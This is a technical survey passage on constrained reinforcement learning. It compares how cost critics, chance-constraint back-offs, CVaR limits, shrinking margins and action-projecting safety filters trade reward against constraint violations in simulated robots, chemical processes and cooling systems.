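The sum runs over the ten nearest stored states, l is the distance to each, and ξ is 0.001. Before rescaling, the extra cost is 3.2 for a state that coincides with all ten, 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 from each, and 0.1 at a distance of 1. The critic learns to predict the real cost plus β times the extra cost.

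The factor β corrects errors in both directions:

β ← max( 0, γⁿ( β − α × error / extra cost ) )

The error is the predicted cost minus the cost measured on recent runs, α is a step size and n counts the updates. If the prediction is 2 too low, α is 0.1 and the extra cost is 1, the part in brackets is β + 0.2. A prediction that is too high lowers β instead.

The factor γⁿ gradually phases out the extra cost. With γ = 0.99, the factor falls below 1% after about 460 updates. Gao and colleagues use this decay to prove that the critic converges to the true cost, but the proof applies to values stored in a table, with every state and action visited infinitely often. A neural network that is still biased once γⁿ is small would receive little further correction.

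The tests of MICE covered four navigation tasks and four speed-limit tasks, with a cost limit of 25, 10 million training steps and six random seeds. The critic's bias moved close to zero. Adding MICE to CPO and to the PID update improved compliance with the limit and kept the reward similar or raised it. On the speed-limit tasks, the cost stayed within the limit throughout training. The evidence is a set of learning curves, with no table of final scores.

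Higher cost estimates alone don't explain the improvement. When Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, the reward fell, and 5 led to more violations than 3. They also trained two critics and used the higher prediction, which reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it because the critics' errors remained correlated.

### When a pessimistic critic makes the policy timid

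A more common remedy is to train several critics and treat their disagreement as a warning. Wu and colleagues replace the predicted cost with:

average prediction + k × standard deviation of the predictions

Suppose five critics predict costs of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28. The average is 24 and the standard deviation is 2.8, so a cautious estimate that adds k standard deviations to the average is 25.4 at k = 0.5 and 29.7 at k = 2. With k = 2 and the same disagreement, the policy meets a limit of 25 only once the average falls to 19.3. If that average is accurate, the policy's true cost is 5.7 below the limit.

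The designer can't set this slack through k alone, because the disagreement between the critics changes during training. Wu and colleagues therefore add a term to the Lagrangian that limits how much the policy moves near a good solution. New data then accumulate in one region, the critics' estimates there converge, and the unintended slack shrinks. In two example tasks, the cost during training became steadier and moved closer to the limit.

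Disagreement between predictions is also an imperfect measure of danger. *BCPPO* (2026) uses it to make policy updates more cautious, but notes that it neither proves an action unsafe nor measures how random the outcome is. Li and colleagues warn that critics can learn so similarly that they agree even about unfamiliar states. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest of four predictions. Its policy was more conservative on a running-robot task where the prediction error was largest, so the extra caution may have come more from poor predictions than from danger.

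Li and colleagues correct the bias on speed-limit tasks by discarding the lowest cost predictions. The final policies had almost no cost, although the limit was 5. They present this as an advantage, and it is one if the designer wants as few violations as possible, but it leaves most of the allowed cost unused. On navigation tasks, they used a cautious upper estimate instead, because discarding too many predictions could hold back learning.

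Overestimating cost can also make it harder for a policy to learn which actions are safer. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) describes a critic trained to overestimate the probability of failure. Suppose the true probability is 60% if a robot steers towards a hazard and 10% if it steers away. If the critic predicts 97% and 95%, the two actions look almost equally bad, so training does little to move the policy towards the safer one.

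### Pessimism only where the critic is unsure

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this with an Uncertain Safety Critic. The critic calculates an uncertainty u for each recorded action, based on how strongly that record could change the critic's parameters. The weight on pessimism is ln(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above average. An action with u = 5 and an above-average predicted cost gets a weight of 3.6, while one with u = 0.1 and a below-average predicted cost gets 0.1.

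After each update, the method also selects the records with the most uncertain predictions and moves those predictions towards the critic's low-uncertainty predictions for similar actions. The table compares the resulting policies with those trained using other critics. DDPG is the same kind of learner without a constraint.

| Task and cost limit | DDPG | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
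|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car driving to goals, 5 | Reward 8.7, cost 5.4 | 7.5, 5.7 | 8.7, 5.3 | 8.8, 5.1 |
| Car pressing buttons, 5 | 6.2, 9.5 | 5.1, 6.0 | 5.5, 5.6 | 6.4, 6.0 |
| Car pressing buttons, more hazards, 5 | 7.5, 10.3 | 2.5, 4.0 | 6.5, 6.5 | 7.7, 6.3 |
| Robot arm reaching, 5 | −4.4, 8.2 | 2.0, 3.2 | −1.5, 3.9 | 3.9, 3.2 |

Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations. In the first button task, the new critic reduced cost by 37% relative to DDPG, which had no constraint. The standard critic matched the new critic's cost to one decimal place and the conservative critic had a lower cost, so the new critic's advantage over them was its higher reward. With the robot arm, the conservative critic led to less reward and more cost than the new one, so its pessimism didn't make the policy safer.

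Bethell and colleagues' other main result is an 83% reduction in the error of the cost gradient. They compared each critic's map of predicted costs with the true map on a task in which a car drives to goals. The squared error in the gradient was 0.10 for the new critic, 0.58 for the standard one and 1.95 for the conservative one. The conservative critic was the best at distinguishing safe places from unsafe ones, but it was poor at predicting how the cost changes from one place to the next. The policy needs this information to move away from a hazard.

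The new critic gave better gradients, but the average cost of policies trained with it was still above the limit in four of the six tasks tested, though in one of them by only 0.05.

### Training without a critic

Another option is to do without critics. SB-TRPO adds up the rewards and costs that actually followed each action, which avoids a critic's bias but leaves more random error. Kanwar and colleagues also tested a version with critics for reward and cost:

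| Task | Without critics | With critics |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot pressing buttons | Reward 1.9, cost 15 | Reward 5.0, cost 36 |
| Car driving to goals | Reward 1.1, cost 16 | Reward 5.9, cost 38 |
| Point robot driving to goals | Reward 2.4, cost 18 | Reward 5.0, cost 25 |

The critics made the policies more aggressive on all three tasks, which Kanwar and colleagues attribute to the difference between the reward and cost signals. The robot gains or loses a little reward at every step as it moves towards or away from its goal, so the reward critic soon becomes fairly accurate. The cost is 1 when the robot touches a hazard and 0 otherwise. At a cost of 15 per 1,000 steps, a critic that always predicted no immediate cost would be right at least 98.5% of the time. The cost critic's feedback about the rare dangerous steps is weak or late, so the policy mostly follows the reward.

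The explanation is plausible, but the table compares using both critics with using neither, so it can't isolate the effect of the cost critic. For CPO, removing the critics had no clear effect. That fits the explanation, because CPO ignores reward while it brings the cost down, so an accurate reward critic has little influence during that time. The comparison also doesn't show whether the version without critics could earn the same extra reward at a lower cost if the designer reduced its safety bias β.

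## How large should a deliberate margin be?

The size of a deliberate margin depends on how much the controlled quantity varies and how much risk the designer accepts. If the quantity follows a bell curve, keeping the risk of crossing the limit to 5% requires a margin of about 1.6 standard deviations, and keeping it to 0.5% requires about 2.6. Designers rarely know the variation before training, so several methods measure it and set the margin from the result.

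A limit on expected cost doesn't provide such a margin. If the car's average cost is 25 and the costs of individual drives are spread evenly on both sides of that average, about half of drives exceed 25. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* gives the same rough figure as its reason for rejecting expected-cost limits in safety-critical plants.

### From accepted risk to back-off

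Suppose a chemical reactor must stay below 420 K. Its peak temperature X varies between batches along a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The designer accepts a probability α that a batch gets too hot:

P( X > 420 ) ≤ α

The limit lies (420 − μ)/σ standard deviations above the average. Let z be the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with probability α. The requirement then becomes (420 − μ)/σ ≥ z, or:

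μ ≤ 420 − zσ

The back-off is therefore zσ, where z is 1.645 for a 5% risk. With σ = 2 K, the back-off is 3.3 K, so the average peak should be at most 416.7 K.

Suppose the reactor has ten temperature sensors, each with its own limit, and the risk that any reading exceeds its limit must stay at 5%. If each limit gets an equal share of 0.5%, z rises to 2.576 and each back-off rises to about 5.2 K. The same problem arises when one limit applies at ten moments during a batch.

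Halving σ to 1 K halves both back-offs, to 1.6 K and 2.6 K. With σ at 2 K, doubling the accepted risk for a single limit from 2.5% to 5% reduces the back-off by less, from 3.9 K to 3.3 K.

### Why splitting the risk is conservative

*Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) uses Boole's inequality to justify splitting the allowed chance of violation equally among the limits. Under this inequality, the chance of breaking at least one limit is at most the sum of the chances of breaking each.

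The sum counts a batch that breaks three limits three times. If the ten sensors vary independently, this rarely matters, and the true risk is 1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9%. If they all rise and fall together, a batch breaks either all ten limits or none, so the true risk is 0.5%. In that case, a back-off of 3.3 K would have been enough, and the other 1.9 K is unnecessary.

Equal shares can also assign risk to limits that are unlikely to be reached. If nine of the sensors never come near their limits, the designer can give the whole 5% risk to the tenth and reduce its back-off to 3.3 K.

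Underestimating σ makes the back-off too small, and a given error multiplies the risk by more when the accepted risk is smaller. If the true σ is 2.4 K rather than the estimated 2 K, a back-off of 3.3 K leaves a risk of 8.5% instead of 5%. A back-off of 5.2 K leaves 1.6% per limit, more than three times the planned 0.5%.

A designer who doubts that the variation follows a bell curve can use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a given average and standard deviation:

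back-off = σ √( (1 − α)/α )

The formula gives a margin of 8.7 K for one limit with a 5% risk of violation, and 28 K for each of ten limits with a 0.5% risk. Mowbray and colleagues note that such back-offs keep a process far from its limits. In their test, three limits shared a risk of 0.1%, so the formula gives a back-off of 55 standard deviations, while 3.4 would be enough under a normal distribution. They therefore multiply each limit's back-off by a factor between 0 and 1 and tune these factors by simulation.

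### Train, simulate, adjust and repeat

The formulas need σ, which depends on the policy. Process-control researchers dealt with this in 2020 and 2021 by measuring violations and adjusting the back-offs. The algorithm in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* has five steps.

1. Train a policy without back-offs.
2. Run it 1,000 times in a simulator. For each limit and time step, set a provisional back-off equal to the distance between the average and a high percentile of the measured values.
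3. Multiply the provisional back-offs by a factor for each limit. Train a new policy for each of several trial factors and simulate it 1,000 times.
4. Count the share of runs that met every limit at every step, and reduce this share to allow for chance in the sample.
5. Use the results so far to predict better factors, retrain, and repeat until the reduced share matches the required probability.

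Because step 4 counts whole runs, the algorithm doesn't have to assume a bell curve or use Boole's inequality. The allowance for chance still adds some margin. A policy that breaks a limit in 1% of runs will have ten such runs in 1,000 on average, but the designer can accept only two in 1,000 to be 99% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%. In the published tests, the search took at most 13 rounds, each starting from the previous policy.

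The tests simulated a tank in which cyanobacteria produce phycocyanin, a pigment. The policy controlled the light and the nitrate supply. Nitrate had to stay below 800 mg per litre, and the pigment could not exceed 11 mg per gram of biomass. Starting concentrations and three process parameters varied between batches. Without back-offs, 49% of batches broke a limit. With back-offs, that rate rounded to zero, and the final pigment concentration fell 2.4%, from 0.167 to 0.163.

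In *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) used a similar loop with Q-learning. They trained one network to predict future reward and others to predict the worst violation still to come. The policy picks the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted worst violation plus back-off is at most zero. The designer can therefore adjust the back-offs after training.

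The table shows both papers' results. The changes in output compare the policies with and without back-offs.

| Simulated process | Violations allowed | Without back-offs | With back-offs | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment, known equations | 1% | 49% | 0% | −2.4% |
| Pigment, model learned from 8 batches | 5% | 76% | 3% | −10.5% |
| Pigment, Q-learning | 1% | 82% | 1% | −1.8% |
| Chemical reactor, Q-learning | 10% | 44% | 9% | −22% |

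Without back-offs, violation rates can exceed 50% because a batch fails if it breaks any limit at any time. In the Q-learning test with pigment, 77% of batches broke the nitrate limit and 24% broke the other limit. The sum of these rates in Boole's inequality is 101%, which overstated the actual failure rate of 82%.

The reactor in the last row had to stay below 420 K and 800 litres. Pan and colleagues attribute its large loss to the smaller range of states that the back-offs allow. But the policy without back-offs may have produced part of its output by overheating the reactor, which it did in 41% of batches. Nobody has calculated the highest output possible at a 10% violation rate, so we can't tell from the 22% loss whether the back-offs were larger than necessary.

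All of these back-offs depend on the simulator being accurate. To test the effect of an inaccurate simulator, Mowbray and colleagues trained a policy on a model fitted to 32 batches of simulated data. The model was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction an uncertainty, and they penalised the policy for entering states where the model was uncertain. They tested the policy on the original equations, with random variation in the parameters.

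In a process producing lutein, another pigment, all 500 test batches under the policy met the limits, though 500 batches are too few to confirm the intended risk of 0.1%. A fixed plan optimised without regard to uncertainty met the limits in only 5% to 7% of batches. The policy scored about 8% lower than the plan.

### Limiting the average of the worst runs

A chance constraint restricts how often a run exceeds the cost limit, but not by how much. If two cars each exceed a limit of 25 in 5% of drives, they satisfy the same chance constraints, even if one incurs a cost of 26 in those drives and the other 1,000.

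Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, distinguishes them. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines it as the average cost of the worst share ε of runs and requires:

CVaR(C) ≤ d

At ε = 5%, the CVaR, which is the average over the worst 5% of drives, is 26 for one car and 1,000 for the other, so the first car slightly exceeds a limit of d = 25 and the second far exceeds it. Any policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the chance constraint with the same ε and d, because if more than 5% of drives exceeded 25, the average of the worst 5% would exceed it too.

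Training programs usually compute CVaR from a formula that doesn't require sorting the runs:

CVaR(C) = min over η of [ η + E[ max(0, C − η) ] / ε ]

The best η is the value at risk, the cost that at most a fraction ε of runs exceed. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) updates the policy with η and the Lagrange multiplier fixed, then updates those two numbers using new runs, and repeats.

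A back-off moves the limit by a chosen distance, whereas a CVaR constraint keeps the limit and applies it to the average cost of the worst outcomes. The distance between the overall average cost and the limit therefore changes with the spread of costs. If the policy becomes more consistent during training, its average cost can move closer to the limit without the designer recalculating the margin. The table shows this distance for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, alongside the distance given by Cantelli's inequality.

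| Accepted share ε | Chance constraint | CVaR | Cantelli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| 0.5% | 5.2 | 5.8 | 28 |
| 0.1% | 6.2 | 6.7 | 63 |

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* shows that, for every distribution, a policy that satisfies the Cantelli condition also satisfies the CVaR limit, and therefore the chance constraint.

CVaR is hard to estimate when ε is small because it depends only on the worst ε share of drives. With 100 drives per round, that is five drives at ε = 5% and less than one at 0.5%. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* therefore uses the mean and variance of all drives. In its tests, its method was the only one that reliably met the chance constraint in all three environments.

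This method can require more slack than the limit allows. At ε = 5%, the slack must be at least 4.4 standard deviations. If the cost of single drives has a standard deviation of 20, that is 87 units, but a limit of 25 allows at most 25. The car's cost would have to vary less from drive to drive. With an average cost of 5, for example, the standard deviation could be at most 4.6. Some tasks may have no policy that meets this requirement.

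Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, an earlier method, calculates CVaR by assuming that total costs follow a bell curve. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that this can fail when costs have a long tail or several peaks. Suppose 97% of drives cost nothing and 3% cost 100. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is 17, so the bell-curve formula gives a CVaR of 38 at ε = 5%, while the true value is 60. Under a limit of 40, the method would accept a policy it should reject.

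When d = 0, CVaR adds nothing to an ordinary expected-cost limit, because both rule out every violation. A tail limit can still create a safety margin if the designer applies it to a physical quantity, as *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* does with velocity. If a car's speed varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s and its fastest 5% of steps must average at most 20 m/s, the car can average at most about 19 m/s overall. At that average, it would still exceed 20 m/s in about 2% of steps.

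### Margins that shrink during learning

A margin that covers the large errors of early training is unnecessarily large later. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, developed FlexDOME, a multiplier method whose margin shrinks on a schedule. In round t it trains against:

C(π) ≤ d − mₜ, where mₜ is proportional to t^(−1/6)

The schedule also contains a logarithm that grows very slowly. FlexDOME adds an entropy bonus and a penalty on large multipliers to damp the usual oscillations, and both weaken at the same rate as the margin.

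Zuo and colleagues measure violations by Σ max(0, C − d), as Stooke and colleagues did for the PID update, so rounds under the limit don't offset rounds over it. They prove that FlexDOME keeps this sum, with high probability, below a bound that hardly grows with the number of rounds T. Earlier methods with a guarantee for the final policy had bounds that grew as T^(6/7) or faster.

Two inequalities explain the result. After an initial period, each round satisfies:

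- reward lost ≤ Eₜ + H ln(A) τₜ + (H/Ξ) mₜ
- violation ≤ max( 0, Eₜ + (4H/Ξ) τₜ − mₜ )

Eₜ is the error remaining from learning, and τₜ is the weight on the bonus and the multiplier penalty. H is the number of steps in a run, A is the number of actions, and Ξ is the slack of some policy strictly inside the limit. The margin increases the lost reward and reduces the violation. Since Eₜ and τₜ shrink at least about as fast as t^(−1/6), a margin that shrinks at this rate can continue to offset them if it starts large enough.

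The term (H/Ξ) mₜ comes from mixing the best policy with the safe one. In the example with three driving policies and a limit of 25, the cautious policy has 25 units of slack. Mixing in 20% cautious driving would therefore give a margin of 5 and lose 0.2 × (9.25 − 4) = 1.05 units of reward. The true loss is only 0.25, because the brisk policy alone provides 5 units of slack.

The total reward lost over T rounds is at most of order T^(5/6), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound on the average loss per round shrinks as T^(−1/6). Halving that bound takes 64 times as many rounds. After a million rounds, the margin is still about a tenth of its starting size.

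The proof applies to tasks with finitely many states and actions and runs of fixed length. At least one policy must have slack, which rules out d = 0. The designer doesn't need to know that policy, but the algorithm needs a value for Ξ because it caps its multiplier at 4H/Ξ.

The bound on violations can also be very large. During the initial period, the margin may be so large that no policy can meet it, and the proof assumes the greatest possible violation in every round. The formula for the length of this period contains H⁹, where H is the number of steps in a run. For five-step runs, H⁹ is about 2 million.

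Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps. They multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too conservative. FlexDOME then kept violations near zero, while the two other methods oscillated and their violations kept adding up. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME lost slightly more reward than the better of the other methods. The experiment supports using a shrinking margin, but one much smaller than the proof uses.

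### Choosing targets from measured outcomes

Some policies take a target reward and a target cost as inputs. Designers train them on recorded runs to predict which action was taken, given the reward and cost the run ended with. The designer can then set a target cost of 20, but the policy may incur a cost of 10 or 40.

Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, correct this with Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS). PLS leaves the trained network alone and searches for the best pair of targets. It starts from a pair known to be safe, runs the policy, and measures the actual reward and cost. A Gaussian process then predicts the average cost for other pairs. PLS tries a new pair only if a cautious estimate of its cost is within the limit. The estimate starts from this upper bound for a pair already considered safe:

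predicted cost + k × standard deviation of the prediction

It then adds the most that the cost could change between the two pairs. Once PLS has explored the safe pairs, it searches them for the one with the highest reward.

The term k × standard deviation has the same form as the back-off zσ, but its standard deviation measures uncertainty about the average cost and shrinks as measurements accumulate. With 100 candidate pairs and a 5% chance of error, k is about 4 for the first measurement and 5 for the tenth. At k = 4, a predicted cost of 14 with a standard deviation of 2 gives an upper bound of 22, which exceeds a limit of 20. If more data reduce the standard deviation to 1, the bound falls to 18.

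Wachi and colleagues compared PLS with six other methods on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 20. Only PLS kept its average cost within the limit on every task, with averages from 0 to 18. One of the other methods used the same kind of network and settings but set its target cost to the limit and its target reward to the highest in the data. The table compares this method with PLS on four tasks. A reward of 0 corresponds to the worst recorded run and 1 to the best.

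| Task | Target cost set to 20 | Targets chosen by PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot circling | Reward 0.47, cost 44.6 | 0.41, 15.4 |
| Drone circling | Reward 0.60, cost 22.4 | 0.59, 18.0 |
| Four-legged robot running | Reward 0.72, cost 18.0 | 0.78, 15.4 |
| Hopping robot with a speed limit | Reward 0.68, cost 2.4 | 0.83, 8.4 |

PLS made the policy more conservative where the policy had broken the limit. It made the hopping robot more aggressive, which raised its reward by 22% and still kept its cost below half the limit. The running robot gained reward and lowered its cost, so its original targets had been a poor choice for both.

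The safety guarantee holds, with a chosen probability, for every pair of targets tried during the search. It requires nearly deterministic dynamics, a known safe starting pair, and a limit on how quickly cost can change with the targets. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate Gaussian process can still lead to a few unsafe trials. They also prove only that the targets are nearly optimal, so there may be a better policy that the trained network can't produce with any targets.

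### What the designer must know in advance

| Method | What the designer needs | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| zσ back-off | The policy's spread, and a tail close to a bell curve | Probability of exceeding each limit |
| Cantelli back-off | The policy's average and spread | Probability of exceeding each limit |
| Train, simulate, adjust | A simulator with realistic variation, and time to run it repeatedly | Probability of any violation in a run |
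| CVaR | Enough runs to observe the tail, or an assumption about its shape | Average cost of the worst runs |
| FlexDOME | A finite list of states and actions, and the slack of some safe policy | Expected cost in each round |
| PLS | Recorded runs, a safe pair of targets, and a limit on how quickly cost changes with them | Expected cost during the search and in use |

With a realistic simulator, the loop from process control is the most direct choice because it counts the violations the designer wants to prevent. It is impractical when violations must be extremely rare. Confirming a rate of at most one in a million takes about three million runs without a violation, and small errors in the simulator could matter more than the count.

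PLS suits a machine with plenty of recorded data and no good simulator, but its limit applies to the average cost across runs. If the cost of single runs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 and at most 5% of runs may exceed 20, the designer must set the PLS limit to 20 − 1.645 × 4 = 13.4. More data would reduce the uncertainty about the average, but this 6.6-unit margin would still be necessary unless the policy became more consistent.

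## Can a safety filter remove the trade-off?

In theory, a policy trained behind a safety filter can earn as much reward as any policy that never breaks the limit, provided the filter blocks every dangerous action and allows every safe one. Real filters rely on imperfect models, so they need a margin of their own. A policy trained behind a filter can also fail badly when run without the filter.

A safety filter sits between the policy and the machine. At each step, it either passes on the policy's action or replaces it with a safer one.

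### Correcting an action with one formula

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, developed an early filter called the safety layer. It keeps a physical quantity q, such as a temperature, at or below a limit q_max. A small network, trained beforehand on 1,000 runs of random actions, predicts how an action a changes q in one step:

q at the next step ≈ q + ⟨g, a⟩

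The network calculates g from the current state, and each entry in g is the effect of one part of the action. If the policy proposes u, the safety layer looks for the closest action that keeps the prediction within the limit:

minimise ½‖a − u‖²  subject to  q + ⟨g, a⟩ ≤ q_max

The solution takes three steps.

1. Add the limit to the objective with a multiplier λ, which gives ½‖a − u‖² + λ( q + ⟨g, a⟩ − q_max ). Setting its gradient to zero gives a = u − λg.
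2. If the proposal would break the limit, the closest allowed action lies exactly on it, so q + ⟨g, u⟩ − λ‖g‖² = q_max.
3. Solve for λ, and set it to zero if the proposal was already safe:

λ = max( 0, ( q + ⟨g, u⟩ − q_max ) / ‖g‖² )

Suppose a data centre is at 26.5 °C with a limit of 27 °C, and the policy proposes to cut fan power and pump power by 2 units each. Each unit cut from fan power adds 0.3 °C, and each unit cut from pump power adds 0.4 °C, so the predicted temperature is 27.9 °C, which is 0.9 °C over the limit. The multiplier is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, and the corrected cuts are 2 − 3.6 × 0.3 = 0.92 for the fans and 2 − 3.6 × 0.4 = 0.56 for the pumps. These cuts raise the predicted temperature by 0.5 °C, exactly to the limit.

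The corrected action always puts the machine on the limit, so any safety margin has to come from the value of q_max. Dalal and colleagues needed a margin because their filter looks only one step ahead. A car at 20 m/s with steps of 0.1 seconds would get its first correction about 2 m from an obstacle, but it needs 25 m to stop. In their simulations, a ball had to stay between 0 and 1 in each direction, and the filter began correcting at 0.1 and 0.9. For a spaceship in a corridor of width 1, the margin was 0.05 at each wall.

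With these gaps, the safety layer had no violations in any of four tasks, each with ten random seeds. Penalising the policy for coming near the walls failed at all six distances that Dalal and colleagues tried. The safety layer also sped up learning, and in the spaceship tasks only the policy with the layer learned to reach the target. The ball's margin probably didn't reduce the reward, because the targets always appeared between 0.2 and 0.8, but it would have put a target next to a wall out of reach.

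The formula handles one binding limit at a time. Near a corner, where more than one limit can bind, a designer can either combine the limits into one by using the distance to the nearest wall or solve a larger optimisation problem.

### Why a perfect filter costs no reward

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that filtering need not reduce the final reward. They call an action safe if every state it could lead to is inside the viability kernel. A perfect filter φ has two properties:

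- Whatever the policy proposes, φ returns a safe action.
- If the proposal is already safe, φ leaves it unchanged.

Together, these mean that the policy can obtain every safe action and no others. The best value V of a state in the filtered task is therefore the same as in the original task restricted to safe actions:

max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] ] = max over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] ]

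On the left, s′ is the state that follows the filtered action. When γ is below 1, each side defines a unique V, so the two tasks have the same best reward. A policy within ε of the best in the filtered task is also within ε of the best safe policy, as long as the filter stays on.

Suppose four actions would lead to total rewards of 4, 7, 9 and 12, and the last one causes a crash. The filter replaces it with emergency braking, which earns 4. The policy can still earn 9 by proposing the action worth 9, so a crude replacement doesn't lower the best achievable reward. If the filter also blocked that action, the best achievable reward would fall to 7.

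The comparison is with the best safe policy, which may earn less than an unsafe one. A perfect filter, like a large penalty for failure, still lets the policy brake at the last possible moment.

### What the proof assumes

| Premise | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| The viability kernel isn't empty, and every run starts inside it | No filter can guarantee safety |
| The filter blocks every unsafe action | The machine can break the limit during training and in use |
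| The filter allows every safe action | The policy may lose reward, as it would with an unnecessary margin |
| The machine, the rewards and the filter don't change over time | A filter designed for new brakes may allow too much when they wear |
| Rewards are bounded, and the training algorithm converges on the filtered task | The policy stays safe but may never reach the best reward |
| The same filter runs in training and in use | Neither the safety nor the reward guarantee applies |

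The second and third premises must hold exactly. If a filter assumes that the car brakes at 5 m/s² when the car can brake at 8 m/s², it intervenes 40 m from the obstacle instead of 25 m. If it assumes 10 m/s², it intervenes only 20 m away, and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

A perfect filter must also account for every possible outcome, however unlikely. The best safe policy therefore includes extra braking distance for a road that may be wet, and filtering doesn't recover the time lost by braking earlier.

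Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car from *Safety-Gymnasium*. One used a network's estimate of how safe a state is. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a learned emergency manoeuvre, and accepted the action if the car stopped within 100 steps. The simulation-based filter had no violations in two tasks with five seeds each. The network-based filter had some, but fewer than CPO or soft actor-critic without a filter. Final rewards with both filters were at least as high as those of the unfiltered methods. In the circle-driving task, the policy with the simulation-based filter earned clearly more than the others and learned faster.

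These results fit the theorem but don't test its claim of optimality, because nobody computed the highest reward achievable safely. The simulating filter isn't perfect in the theorem's sense, since it rejects an action whenever its own emergency manoeuvre fails, even if a better one would work. The extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that the network-based filter's safety threshold was tuned to 0.4 on one task and 0.1 on the other by trying several values and comparing reward and violations. Both filters also counted coming within 2 cm of an obstacle as a failure.

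### Part of the environment or part of the policy?

A designer can connect the filter to the training algorithm in two ways. If the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm records the proposed action and learns its consequences, with no information about the filter. If the filter is part of the policy, the algorithm evaluates the corrected action and calculates how a change in the proposal would change the correction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best achievable reward is the same either way. Learning can still differ because many proposals lead to the same executed action, an effect the paper calls action aliasing.

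In the data centre, the filter turned cuts of (2, 2) into (0.92, 0.56). If the policy proposes (2.3, 2.4) instead, the predicted excess rises from 0.9 to 1.15 °C and the multiplier from 3.6 to 4.6, but the corrected action is still (0.92, 0.56). The two proposals differ by g, and the filter corrects every unsafe proposal along that line to the same action, with the same reward.

With the filter in the environment, an accurate critic is therefore flat in the direction of g and gives the policy no reason to move back towards the limit. With the filter in the policy, the same information disappears in the chain rule. When the filter intervenes, the matrix that converts a change in the proposal into a change in the executed action is:

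I − ggᵀ/‖g‖²

where I is the identity matrix. For g = (0.3, 0.4) its rows are (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and multiplying it by g gives zero.

A safety filter can hold a policy at the limit even when the policy would earn more reward further inside it. Suppose the data centre would earn more reward at 26 °C than at 27 °C. A policy that proposes cuts of (2, 2) needs to move in the direction −g, but the gradient in that direction is zero. Markgraf and colleagues show a similar case in which a simulated quadrotor has to balance. The best action was safe, but in both arrangements the policy settled on a proposal that the filter turned into a worse action.

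When the filter is part of the environment, an inaccurate critic can help, because its estimates are rarely perfectly flat and may still provide a useful slope. But the zero in the matrix is exact and remains however poor the critic is.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each correction:

w‖u − a‖²

With w = 1, the penalty is 3.24 for proposing (2, 2) and 5.29 for proposing (2.3, 2.4), so training can now distinguish the two proposals. Training also counts future penalties, so the policy learns to avoid states in which the filter would soon intervene. That can create a safety margin, which lowers the reward if the best safe behaviour is at the limit.

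When the filter is part of the policy, designers often add the penalty directly to the policy's training objective. This penalty depends only on the current correction, so it can move a proposed action to the edge of the safe set but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose a separate critic that estimates future penalties, which can move the proposed action into the interior of the set.

The comparison covered four simulated tasks, with training repeated seven times for each. When TD3, a learner whose policy returns a single action per state, was trained without penalties, putting the filter in the environment or in the policy gave similar results on a pendulum. Putting it in the environment was clearly better on the quadrotor, a building's energy system and a navigation task. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge.

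Adding a penalty changed the ranking. On every task, at least one improved version with the filter in the policy matched or beat the penalised version with the filter in the environment. The penalty critic worked better on the pendulum, the quadrotor and the energy system, and the simpler penalty in navigation, where the most rewarding actions usually lay outside the safe set. These comparisons use the best of four values of w for each method, so a designer who can't try several may get worse results.

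The two arrangements produce identical updates with A2C, which draws its actions at random and uses a critic that evaluates only states. Penalties greatly improved the pendulum and quadrotor results but slightly worsened navigation.

Putting the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing time as putting it in the environment. The environment is therefore a sensible default place for the filter, with a penalty added where the best behaviour is well inside the limit.

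### How an uncertain model brings the margin back

A filter that predicts the next state must allow for errors in its prediction. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) sets the size of this allowance with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound the next one.

Suppose the model has made 99 predictions and the designer accepts a 2% chance that the bound fails. The method sorts the 99 errors and takes the 98th smallest as the bound Γ. If the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, it is at most Γ with probability at least 98%. In general, with t past errors and a failure probability δ, the bound is the error with rank (t + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. At δ = 2%, the method needs at least 49 past errors.

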